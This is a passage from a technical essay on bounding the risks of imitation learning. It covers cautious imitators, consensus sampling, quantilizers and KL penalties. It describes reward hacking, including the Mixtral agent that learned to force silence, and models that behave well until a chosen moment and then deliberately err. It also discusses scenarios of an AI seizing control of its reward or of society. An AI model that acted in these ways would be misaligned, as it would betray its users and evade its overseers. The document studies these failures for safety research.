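If the two models start with equal weight and B is right, each query in which the clerk forwards the request multiplies the odds of B by 4 (0.4/0.1). Each query in which the clerk answers divides them by 1.5 (0.9/0.6). With α = 0.01, the imitator drops model A once the odds pass 99 to 1, which typically takes 15 to 20 queries. It then copies B exactly and never queries again.

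While the true model is among those kept, the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to an action is at most the true one. So the imitator, acting on its own, is never more likely than the clerk to take that action. If the query probability is θ, queries add θ times the clerk's probability. The total is then at most (1 + θ) times the clerk's probability, which is zero for any action clerks never take. Forwarding reaches this limit in the table when A is right (0.13 = 1.3 × 0.1).

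If an imitator averaged the models, as an ordinary forecaster does, it would still occasionally erase records even after a million clean sessions. Under the same uncertainty, the cautious imitator has a small chance of making a query instead.

In the extreme case of the dissolved company, one kept model assigns probability 1 to erasing the files and another assigns probability 1 to preserving them. The lowest probability of each action is therefore zero, and the imitator is certain to query. In the earlier example with 1,440 types of rare customer, 1,440 queries would permanently settle every rule. But the imitator is guaranteed to keep the true model among 2¹⁴⁴⁰ equally plausible ones only if α is below about 10⁻⁴³³.

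### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. All the theorems require w > 0, so they cover only the realizable case.

The true model stays among those kept for the entire run with probability at least 1 − α/w. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues track the inverse of the true model's weight. This inverse is positive, starts at 1/w, and has an expected value that never rises, so its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α/w. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same argument to bound the probability that an action causes harm. If the true model drops out, the mistake may be permanent, because the imitator learns only from queries and does not query when the remaining models agree.

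A second theorem limits the queries. The expected sum of θ³ over the whole run is at most

s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

where |A| is the number of actions. The sum of the *squared* disagreements between the kept models would be finite if the imitator saw the demonstrator act at every step. It sees this only when it queries, which adds a third factor of θ. The imitator may go on querying forever, but less and less often.

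The theorem on rare events compares two probabilities. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator causes some bad event within t steps, and q the probability that the imitator does so while keeping the true model throughout. The environment and the demonstrator must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The theorem then follows from an inequality that can be written as

ln(q/p) ≤ (t² s / q)^(1/3)

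If p falls towards zero, q must fall too, but only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/p))³.

With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, s is 504 million. For t = 100, the right-hand side is about 17,145 even when q is 1. The theorem therefore rules nothing out unless p is below exp(−17,145), or one in 10⁷⁴⁴⁶. The clerks' rate of one in a billion, about exp(−20.7), is far above that threshold.

A cruder argument gives a tighter bound here. The factor 1 + θ is never more than 2, so over 100 steps q is at most 2¹⁰⁰ times p, which is informative once p is below about 10⁻³⁰. With these values, the theorem improves on this bound only for runs of more than 1.5 billion steps. The other guarantees are just as loose. The bound on the average query rate falls below 1 percent only after about 500 trillion steps. The imitator also has up to a 10 percent chance (α/w) of dropping the true model, in which case the theorem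 guarantees nothing. Reducing that chance to one in a billion requires α = 10⁻¹⁰, which raises s to about 5 × 10³².

In an online discussion of the work, Michael Cohen said he thought the imitator's chance of a catastrophe could be held to just above the demonstrator's, but he had not proved it. He was 75 percent confident that the obstacle was the proof technique and not the algorithm.

The factor 1 + θ supports him, because the product of these factors is at most e, or about 2.7, in sessions where the query probabilities add up to no more than 1. A company could enforce this limit by handing the rest of a session to a clerk before the total passes 1. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it would then wrongly erase records in at most about 2.7 sessions per billion. Ordinary accuracy guarantees don't cap the ratio this way, but enforcing the cap takes up clerks' time. The published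 theorem is much weaker because it has to allow for bad events during unusually long stretches of querying.

### A test with half a million models

Cohen and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a toy problem in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request, she decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of her. A client leaves if the recommendations become clearly inconsistent with their tastes, so someone who always wants a star leaves after a single restaurant without one.

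With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of about 487 queries in 32,768 steps over 20 runs. Most steps had no request, so it queried on about 4 percent of requests. No client left. At step 1,000 of one run, the kept models assigned one combination of features probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, and the imitator cautiously used the lowest, 0.11.

The algorithm performs far better here than its theorems guarantee. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum cannot exceed the number of steps anyway, so the bound adds no constraint. However, the experiment was set up so that the travel agent was one of the listed models. By the 3/n rule, 20 runs without a loss are also compatible with a loss rate as high as about one client in every seven runs.

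### The dispute over the true model's weight

Michael Cohen's AI Alignment Forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) presented the algorithm as protection against models that predict people well until a chosen moment and then deliberately err. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied with a hard case.

Suppose there are N equally plausible models of a clerk, one of them right, and N decisions to make. At each decision, a different model disagrees with all the others. The dissenting model is wrong at every decision but one, where it is the right model and following the others would cause a catastrophe. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to query the clerk every time. With a million models, that means a million queries, whereas 20 would be enough if each query eliminated half of the models.

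The number of queries in this case grows as 1/w. Christiano thought that w for a realistic model of a person might be below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would require more queries than any company could make.

Cohen accepted the arithmetic and added that his own proven bound was worse. Since α has to be smaller than w, s grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. But he thought the case was preposterous in practice. Most wrong models make mistakes on ordinary data, so the first queries would eliminate them. The remaining models would predict as well as the true one except at selected moments. The number of further queries would depend on those models' weight relative to the true one.

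Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a repair that makes this ratio explicit for the case of two actions and deterministic models. Her version assumes that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ and that the harmful models have a combined prior weight of at most ε. It discards every model with a weight below δ, then takes an action only if the models in favour outweigh those against by more than ε, or if no remaining model is against. Otherwise it queries. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* contains the full exchange.

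Each query removes about half of the remaining weight until that weight nears ε, which takes roughly log₂(1/ε) queries. After that, each query removes at least one model with a weight of at least δ, so at most about ε/δ more queries remain. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, the total is at most about 1,010 queries, whereas the hard case could take a million.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for people who never vary, and expected it to be on the order of (ε/δ)² for people who do. But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If describing a model of a person takes a trillion bits, a harmful model only 100 bits shorter would have 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. Cohen guessed that the true model would be shorter, because a model that deliberately errs must compute both the right answer and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that part of a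 program can take longer to write down than the whole, if a short program generates the whole. He added that if Cohen were right, the simplest model that fits would be enough, and the cautious imitator would be unnecessary. Cohen said this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

Neither of them had a measurement of ε/δ, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one for a large network. The company would have to choose α or δ without knowing whether its choice was safe. Cohen and colleagues offer no general guidance on this, and they concede that a list of models containing the true demonstrator is often infeasible.

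Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment," objected that the method treats learning as perfect Bayesian updating. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which produces one model at a time, not a weighted list of alternatives. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points, but Hubinger expected them to be highly correlated. If they all make the same error, they agree, so the imitator doesn't query.

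Some engineers already use this approximation. In 2019, Menda and others built a variant of DAgger that defers to the demonstrator when a group of imitators disagrees enough, and found it more robust. Their variant has no comparable guarantee for rare events.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Another approach replaces the list of weighted models with a measure of similarity. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, and measures success by the chance that the agent finishes the whole run without a catastrophe.

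The first result is negative. If the agent asks the mentor for help at a rate that falls to zero, in the worst case it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action. An answer in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in every section where it has not asked.

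The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The other, *local generalization*, limits the damage from reusing old advice. If the agent is in situation x and does what the mentor advised in situation x′, then

added chance of catastrophe ≤ L × distance between x and x′

for some fixed number L. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, which gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor. It also asks at random from time to time, and whenever its situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take.

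As the run gets longer, both the share of steps with a question and the agent's *total* added risk of catastrophe fall to zero. How fast they fall depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The rates below are for a run of a billion steps and ignore constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question | Added risk over the whole run |
| --- | --- | --- |
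| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% |
| 100 | 95% | 90% |

A customer's letter would probably need far more than ten dimensions. The method avoids the Bayesian calculation but also requires a lot of computation, because the agent keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the class of policies. With one dimension, a billion steps and a class with a VC dimension (a measure of complexity) of 10, the approximation can contain about 10⁷⁶ policies.

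Local generalization also assumes away part of the problem, because it rules out a letter that is very similar to a familiar one but calls for a completely different action, with disastrous consequences if the agent gets it wrong. Under this assumption, an oddly worded letter that makes all three of the assistant's checks fail together is harmless only if the distance measure places it far from familiar letters.

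*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions can't be undone. It again assumes local generalization, and the guarantee again weakens rapidly as the number of dimensions grows.

Work on the Bayesian approach has also continued, but not towards a system a company could run. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximizes reward instead of imitating. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out assigning some probability to large negative rewards. After a long run of good rewards, it has, by its own estimate, little to gain from anything new and much to lose. When its expected reward falls below a threshold, a mentor takes over.

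They prove that the agent will never cause an event that a short computer program could recognize unless a mentor has caused it first. This guarantee holds however rare the event is, but it lapses once a mentor has caused the event, so a single wrongful erasure by a clerk would end the protection against erasures. The agent must also let mentors act at random times to learn from them. On the published schedule, an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead would still let mentors act about 70 percent of the time after a million steps and 4 percent after a trillion. The agent's beliefs rest on an idealized prior over environments, which no computer can calculate exactly.

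### Requiring several models to agree

Language models make a cheaper form of caution possible, because they can report the exact probability of any answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models on the assumption that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. Their sampler works in rounds:

1. It picks one of the models at random and draws an answer from it.
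2. It computes the probability of that answer under all k models.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

The probability of a harmful answer is then at most R times its average probability under the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "harmful", so the company doesn't need to choose one. Suppose two assistants each recommend a wrongful erasure in one answer in a billion, and a third, which someone has tampered with, does so half the time. Picking an assistant at random would produce such an answer about one time in six. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 10 would produce one at most once in 100 million times.

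The rule closely resembles the cautious imitator's. With s = 1 and R = 1, each answer appears with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it, and abstaining takes the place of a query. But Cohen and colleagues need the true demonstrator to be on the list, while Kalai and colleagues need some of the models to be safe.

The method will abstain constantly unless the safe models also overlap, meaning that they give similar probabilities to the same answers. For the earlier pair of policies, which answer requests with probability 0.9 and 0.8, the overlap is only about 0.15 over 100 independent choices and below 0.00005 over 1,000. If two of three models are this pair, the theorem requires about 60 rounds to bring abstention below 1 percent over 100 choices, which raises the permitted risk to about 60 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless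 language models may overlap very little on long answers, and leave open how to extend the method to agents that interact with the world over many steps.

An experiment tested consensus sampling on images from three sources, one of which invisibly hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture it made. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one of these pictures. It abstained 37 percent of the time when allowed one round and never when allowed four. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third stood out by giving its own picture a probability of 1. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), adds a step that excludes models judged unsafe for a task from the group.

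For an imitator of people, the more serious limit is that the cap is relative to the other models, not to the clerks. Three assistants trained on the same million sessions lack the same rare cases and may fill the gaps in the same way. If the safest of them wrongly erases records in one session in 500, their consensus can't be guaranteed to do better than that unless it often abstains.

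## What happens when an optimizer chooses among the imitator's actions?

A company usually wants an assistant that is better than its average clerk. So it will typically score the assistant's sessions, for example by how quickly they resolve the customer's problem, and use an *optimizer*, a program that searches for behaviour with high scores. No score covers everything the company cares about. If erasing a customer's records ends complaints quickly, the optimizer may find that behaviour even though no clerk would do it.

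The usual precaution is to tie the optimizer to a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action under ordinary human behaviour. As *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out, nobody knows how to write this distribution down, and the natural substitute is a model trained on what people do. The optimizer then looks for whatever scores well among the imitator's actions, including those that are possible only because the imitator has copied the clerks wrongly.

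### Choosing from the best one percent

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an optimizer of this kind called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer ranks all the actions the base distribution could produce by their scores, then samples at random from the best-scoring fraction q. When q = 1, it only imitates. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action the base distribution allows.

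Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. An action that it keeps has probability D(a)/q, one that it drops has probability zero, and one on the boundary falls in between. So for every action

probability under the quantilizer ≤ D(a)/q

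*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives this proof. Summing the bound over actions extends it to any set of actions, and to the expected value of any non-negative measure of harm. With q = 0.01, no kind of harm becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, however badly the company chose its score.

A company can get the same protection by sampling 100 answers from the imitator and using the one with the highest score. The chosen answer can be harmful only if at least one of the 100 is, and the chance of that is at most 100 times the chance that a single sampled answer is harmful.

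Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected score under the same cap. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why the cap matters. If a method is much more likely than people to take some action, all the hidden harm may lie in that action. Even an optimizer that trades score against human-likeness can have this problem if it always picks the single action that best balances the two.

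### The same cap with a learned base

The cap is relative to the base distribution that the company actually uses. Let p be the probability that a clerk's session contains a wrongful erasure, and suppose the imitator's probability may be as high as p + ε. Then

rate of wrongful erasures ≤ p/q + ε/q

so the quantilizer can magnify the imitator's error by the same factor as the clerks' own mistakes. With q = 0.01 and the true distribution of clerks, the clerks' rate of one in a billion becomes at most one in ten million, or about one erasure a day at ten million sessions. But the accuracy guarantee for the learned assistant permits a rate of 0.002. Dividing that by 0.01 gives 0.2, or two million erasures a day.

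The quantilizer reaches this limit if every session with an erasure scores in the top 1 percent, because erasures then make up a fifth of that group. If the score is unrelated to erasures, their rate stays at 0.002, and if sessions with erasures score badly, erasures disappear. The 0.002 is the theorem's upper bound, not a measured rate. More data would lower it, but guaranteeing a rate below one in a million for the quantilizer would take about 430 billion recorded sessions, compared with two billion for the imitator alone.

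All of this assumes that the quantilizer ranks whole sessions. If it ranks single actions, the factors multiply across steps. *SPoRt* (2025), which uses such a cap to train controllers, finds the resulting bound best suited to short tasks. To keep the factor for a 100-step session at 100, the assistant could make each action at most 1.047 times as likely, so it could drop only the lowest-scoring 4.5 percent of choices at each step.

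Repetition causes a similar problem across sessions. Suppose clerks give a goodwill refund in one session in 100, and refunds earn the highest customer ratings. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may then give a refund in every session. The cap would still hold in each session, but every customer that day would be certain to get a refund, which might bankrupt the company. MIRI's summary mentions that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

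### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded being far to the right instead of reaching the finish. In Hopper, it rewarded a simulated walker for leaning forward instead of moving forward. Video Pinball used the ordinary game score, which a player could raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a tactic the designer disapproved of. People supplied 901 recorded runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. The quantilizers were networks trained by behaviour cloning on only the best-scoring share of these runs.

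Optimizers trained on the score alone exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard. But quantilizing clearly improved on plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with q = 0.01. It did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including Pinball, the only game where Taylor's guarantee applied in theory. One possible reason for the poor result in Pinball is that the best 1 percent of 380 games is only about four games, which is very little data to learn from.

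The guarantee applies only when the effects that the score leaves out can be much worse than expected but not much better. For example, clerks who check a customer's identity take longer, so a quantilizer that ranks sessions by speed may drop the checks altogether. The cap limits how much more often harmful actions occur, but it doesn't prevent useful actions from becoming rare or disappearing.

Making a quantilizer more useful can also make it less safe. If clerks solve a difficult problem in one attempt in a million, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to solve it reliably. That q may also make any harmful action a million times as likely.

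### Staying close by a KL penalty

Developers of language models more often use *KL regularization*. They train a policy π to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(π‖base)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), such penalties are one of the standard ways of keeping a fine-tuned model near its starting point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without the penalty the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring answer, or a few that tie for it. With the penalty, the best policy is

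π(x) = base(x) × exp(reward(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward for a whole session lies between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no session becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely. At β = 0.217 this is a factor of 100, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But if each of 100 steps can earn a reward of 1, the factor is 100¹⁰⁰.

Another version caps the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. Making an event certain when its probability under the base is p requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p) *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. That is 6.2 nats for a probability of 0.002 and 20.7 for one in a billion. The table gives the highest rate of wrongful erasure that each rule permits.

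| Rule | Base: clerks who never erase | Base: clerks who erase once in a billion sessions | Base: imitator that erases at 0.002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0 | 0.0000001 | 0.2 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.217, reward from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.0000001 | 0.17 |
| KL budget of 1 nat | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| KL budget of 10 nats | 0 | 0.52 | 1 |

Like the reverse KL guarantee discussed earlier, a budget reliably prevents only actions that have zero probability under the base distribution, and a learned imitator gives very few actions zero probability. If clerks erase records in one session per billion and the imitator models them perfectly, an optimizer with a budget of 10 nats could still erase records in half of its sessions.

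Total variation would be a worse choice. Cohen and colleagues prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an optimizer limited by total variation raises the probability only of actions that maximize the expected score, even if the base distribution is a perfect copy of a trusted person. An optimizer shouldn't be allowed to do this when maximizing the score is itself dangerous.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) proves that, in a simple planning task, a KL penalty keeps the model's answers varied and stops options that are rare under the base model from becoming very common. But this limit on rare options lowers accuracy if the base model gave too little probability to a good option.

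### Close to the copy, far from the person

KL divergence differs from ordinary distance in a way that matters here. If two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other. KL divergence has no such rule. Cohen and colleagues show that for any ε above zero, a trusted policy τ, its imitation β and an optimized policy π can satisfy

KL(τ‖β) ≤ ε and KL(π‖β) ≤ ε, but KL(π‖τ) = ∞

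In the earlier example, clerks never erase records, but the imitator does so in 0.5 percent of sessions. An optimizer that raises the rate to 5 percent is only 0.07 nats from the imitator, so the penalty is very small for a tenfold increase in something the clerks never do.

### Why a very good predictor can still be a weak restraint

Better training would reduce the 0.5 percent in that example. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns a problem that remains when the imitator is an ideal predictor.

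The imitator considers every computer program that could predict the demonstrator. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler programs count for more. Bayes' rule then updates the weights as data arrive. This method is called *Solomonoff induction*, and no real computer can carry it out exactly.

Suppose the office receives its first letter in Icelandic. The records contain no such letter, so they fit two programs equally well: one that predicts clerks will carry on as usual, and one that predicts they will behave normally until the first Icelandic letter and then do whatever maximizes the score. The second program is absurd, but the imitator gives it some weight because it is only slightly longer than the first.

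In the theorem, ξ is the imitator, U is the utility function that the optimizer maximizes, and E is an event that has just happened for the first time. K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. For any value v below the best achievable expected utility, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) + d bits

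The third term is the length of a description of a single number, v multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers a small amount of general-purpose code. One bit is 0.69 nats. The published statement has a constant about twice as large, but the proof gives this one:

1. Take any program in the imitator's collection. Make a second program that behaves identically until E happens and then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it.
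2. The second program needs extra code to recognize E, compute U and know when the search has succeeded. Call the extra length Δ bits. Its starting weight is then at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, programs that switch to the high-scoring policy therefore hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
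5. The imitator thus gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The KL divergence from that policy to the imitator is at most Δ bits.

If Δ is 100, the imitator has about one chance in 10³⁰ of making the switch by itself, so no test would reveal it. An optimizer can make the switch certain while diverging from the imitator by at most 69 nats.

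That is more than the budgets in the table, but it covers the entire remaining run, however long. The imitator treats the optimizer's actions as evidence about the clerks, which is the self-delusion described earlier. After a few strange actions, it assigns a high probability to further ones, so they use almost none of the budget. The optimizer can also accumulate unused budget. If the company allows 0.001 nats per action, an optimizer that imitates the clerks perfectly for 690 sessions of 100 actions has 69 nats available when the Icelandic letter arrives.

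More training data hardly helps. The number of recorded actions does not appear in the bound, and data matter only because, as more simple events occur, the simplest one that has not yet occurred takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching step one trillion is unprecedented until it happens, but its description is very short.

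Cohen and colleagues base the claim that a high score is harmful on other work, not on the theorem. The argument there is that a capable agent could get the most reward by seizing control of how people assign it. The theorem shows that a KL limit above the bound would not exclude the policy, but not that training will find it. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm, but they argue that it formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem there is a warning about systems that reason more and more carefully.

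Rewards may be easier than human behaviour to extrapolate to new situations. For example, a program can recognize that it has won a chess game without knowing which moves a person would have played. This is one reply to the objection that an agent able to predict rewards in a new situation could probably predict normal human behaviour there too.

Ebtekar and Cohen later used the same observation to build a safeguard. They designed their agent to become pessimistic at moments that a short program can identify as new. The agent hands control to a mentor when its expected reward falls too low.

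### The Mixtral experiment

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with unmodified Mixtral as the base policy. Mixtral also played the student. A separate program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

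The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. They couldn't find a setting that worked, because the agent either ignored the penalty once it found a high-scoring strategy or never learned anything. So they gave the agent a strict KL budget for the whole conversation, 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent exchanges are so short that many fit into one conversation. Most of the agents' permitted divergence from the base model went into the first few empty messages. After those, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it added very little divergence. The agents allowed 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. Those allowed 10 nats could not do this within their limit, and did not manage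 to keep the student silent throughout.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. In every comparison it preferred the less optimized policy.

| Comparison | Less optimized policy judged better | Less optimized policy judged more complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

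The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the allowance per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A policy with a low average KL per token is therefore not necessarily close to its base policy, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total KL.

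A divergence of ten nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers respond to a student with repeated silence even that often in the human conversations behind the training data. If they are right, the agent was further from people than from the base model. But this is a guess, because they did not count how often such silence occurs in the data.

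The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an optimizer can find a simple behaviour that the base model rarely produces and make it permanent with little KL divergence from that model. The theorem also needs high-scoring policies to be simple because they score highly. The experiment does not show this, since silence is simple regardless of its score. The harm was mild, a single weak model judged the transcripts, and the researchers left out one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent had not learned to earn much reward.

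Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a stronger base model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a case study rather than a replication, describes a similar failure in language model training, in which reward improves, KL divergence levels off and each answer looks good, but the answers as a group lose their variety. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) moves in the opposite direction, modifying the penalty to encourage exploration at tokens where the model has to decide something outside its earlier training data. This suits a small GPT-2 model learning arithmetic, where mistakes are harmless, but in Cohen and colleagues' account the penalty is already too weak in unfamiliar situations.

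### Using a cautious imitator as the base

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the ordinary imitator with the cautious one that gives each action the lowest probability found among the plausible models of the demonstrator. Write ν for this imitator and μ for the true demonstrator. As long as the true model is among those considered plausible, ν(x) ≤ μ(x) for every action x. The proof then takes one line:

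KL(π‖ν) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/ν(x)) ≥ Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/μ(x)) = KL(π‖μ)

Any policy within the KL budget of the cautious imitator is therefore within the same budget of the real person. If clerks never erase records, ν gives erasure zero probability, and so does every policy with a finite KL divergence from ν.

For things that clerks do rarely rather than never, the remedy has the same weakness as other KL budgets. By the table above, a budget of 10 nats would still allow erasures in half of all sessions when the clerks' rate is one in a billion. A quantilizer with the cautious imitator as its base would do better in principle. The imitator's rate can't exceed the clerks', so with q = 0.01 the quantilizer's rate would be at most one in ten million, instead of 0.2.

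The drawback is that the optimizer may have to refuse to act. For the earlier pair of models that disagreed about how often clerks answer a request, the cautious imitator's probabilities add up to only 0.7. An optimizer that always acts must therefore diverge from the imitator by at least −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats, on each such step. It would reach a limit of 10 nats in 28 steps without gaining anything. If the models disagree completely, every action makes the divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to choose and, where possible, ask a person.

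The researchers have not tested this, because nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator for a large network. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. They also accept that keeping a system near human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass people.

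*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) offers a more practical form of caution for systems that generate several answers and pick the best. Its method lowers the estimated reward of answers that look atypical for the language model, because reward estimates are least reliable for those answers. This makes errors in the reward harder to exploit, but it protects less against errors in the imitation, since an answer that the model wrongly treats as typical receives no penalty.

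## Are the errors that remain likely to be harmless or dangerous?

Suppose that in one session in 500, the office assistant does something no clerk would do. It might put letters in the wrong folders or send customers' money to strangers. Every distance discussed so far would be the same in both cases, because these distances measure how often a copy behaves differently, not what it does instead. To judge the danger, we also need to know what kinds of error training tends to produce.

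Cohen and Hutter (AI Magazine, November 2025) expect imitation training to move a system away from behaviour that would lead to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would then accept human extinction. A system that did both would be easy to tell from a human, and imitation training works by removing such differences. Cohen and Hutter do consider extinction a real risk from agents that plan over the long term to earn reward, and they want regulators to treat imitators differently.

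However, as with wrongful erasures, an assistant could copy the clerks perfectly in all but one session in a million, try to seize power in that one, and still count as an excellent imitation overall. Training tends to reduce differences that show up in recorded situations, so the argument also needs a reason to think that the imitator won't become very unlike a person in other situations.

A single slip can erase a customer's records, but ordinary slips are unlikely to add up to seizing control of a society, because that would take a long series of actions that all serve the same end. If a malfunctioning assistant had a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the necessary action at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of getting through 50 steps would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A wrong aim is more dangerous than a slip because it steers every later action in the same direction. The critics whom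 Cohen and Hutter answer try to explain how imitation training could produce such an error.

### Planning with slightly wrong aims

David Krueger argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a program that predicts people's decisions well probably learns to plan, because people plan. A flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn roughly the process behind human decisions, but probably not exactly, so it might plan towards something that nobody wants. In Krueger's example, a person looks only a limited distance ahead, or cares only up to a point about getting more of something, and the model learns the same kind of planning without the limit.

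A clerk, for instance, wants to settle today's complaint, but an assistant trained to imitate the clerk might learn to minimize all future complaints. As long as the assistant can only reply to letters, forward them and close cases, the two aims may lead to nearly the same actions. If the company later gives it control of the telephone system, it might disconnect the phones to prevent customers from complaining.

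Cohen and Hutter answer a stronger version of the argument, in which a learner adopts "achieve this optimally" because it is a simpler idea than "achieve this as a human would". They reply that no human has ever acted optimally in the dangerous sense, which includes taking over the world just to be sure of success. Even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from a planner like that, so the records of human behavior would rule out the first idea. A learner could still model people as acting optimally in a few special situations, but that explanation is more complicated than one without exceptions. And if the right explanation is only a small change away from the wrong one, an advanced learning algorithm will probably find it.

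This reply is convincing when people had the chance to do what an unlimited planner would do and didn't. If clerks could have taken money from the till every day for twenty years and never did, that rules out many aims. The reply is less convincing when people had few options, because their records fit several aims equally well, as in the telephone example. More generally, the same behaviour can fit different aims. A clerk who forwards every difficult case may want experts to handle it or may want less work.

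Krueger has also suggested that a neural network might first learn that people plan, and only later learn the limits and shortcuts in how they do it. In between, it would plan without those limits and shortcuts. In behaviour cloning this phase should do little harm by itself, because the model takes no actions during training. But training may stop before the model has learned every limit, and the model is most likely to miss those that matter only in rare situations. Krueger was quite uncertain how serious the problem is, and accepted that mistakes in imitating people might be fairly harmless.

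### Hypotheses that fail at chosen moments

In 2016, Paul Christiano made an argument about Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight. Some short programs describe entire universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of those universes. As Mark Xu puts it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), many programs will contain agents with preferences that will try to influence the predictor and succeed.

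The beings would first broadcast data that match human behaviour on Earth, so that the predictor comes to trust the program that contains them. At a decisive moment, they would broadcast something false. An imitator would then take an action that no person would take, chosen to serve the beings' interests. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks this argument is possibly rather than likely correct for the AI systems people will end up building.

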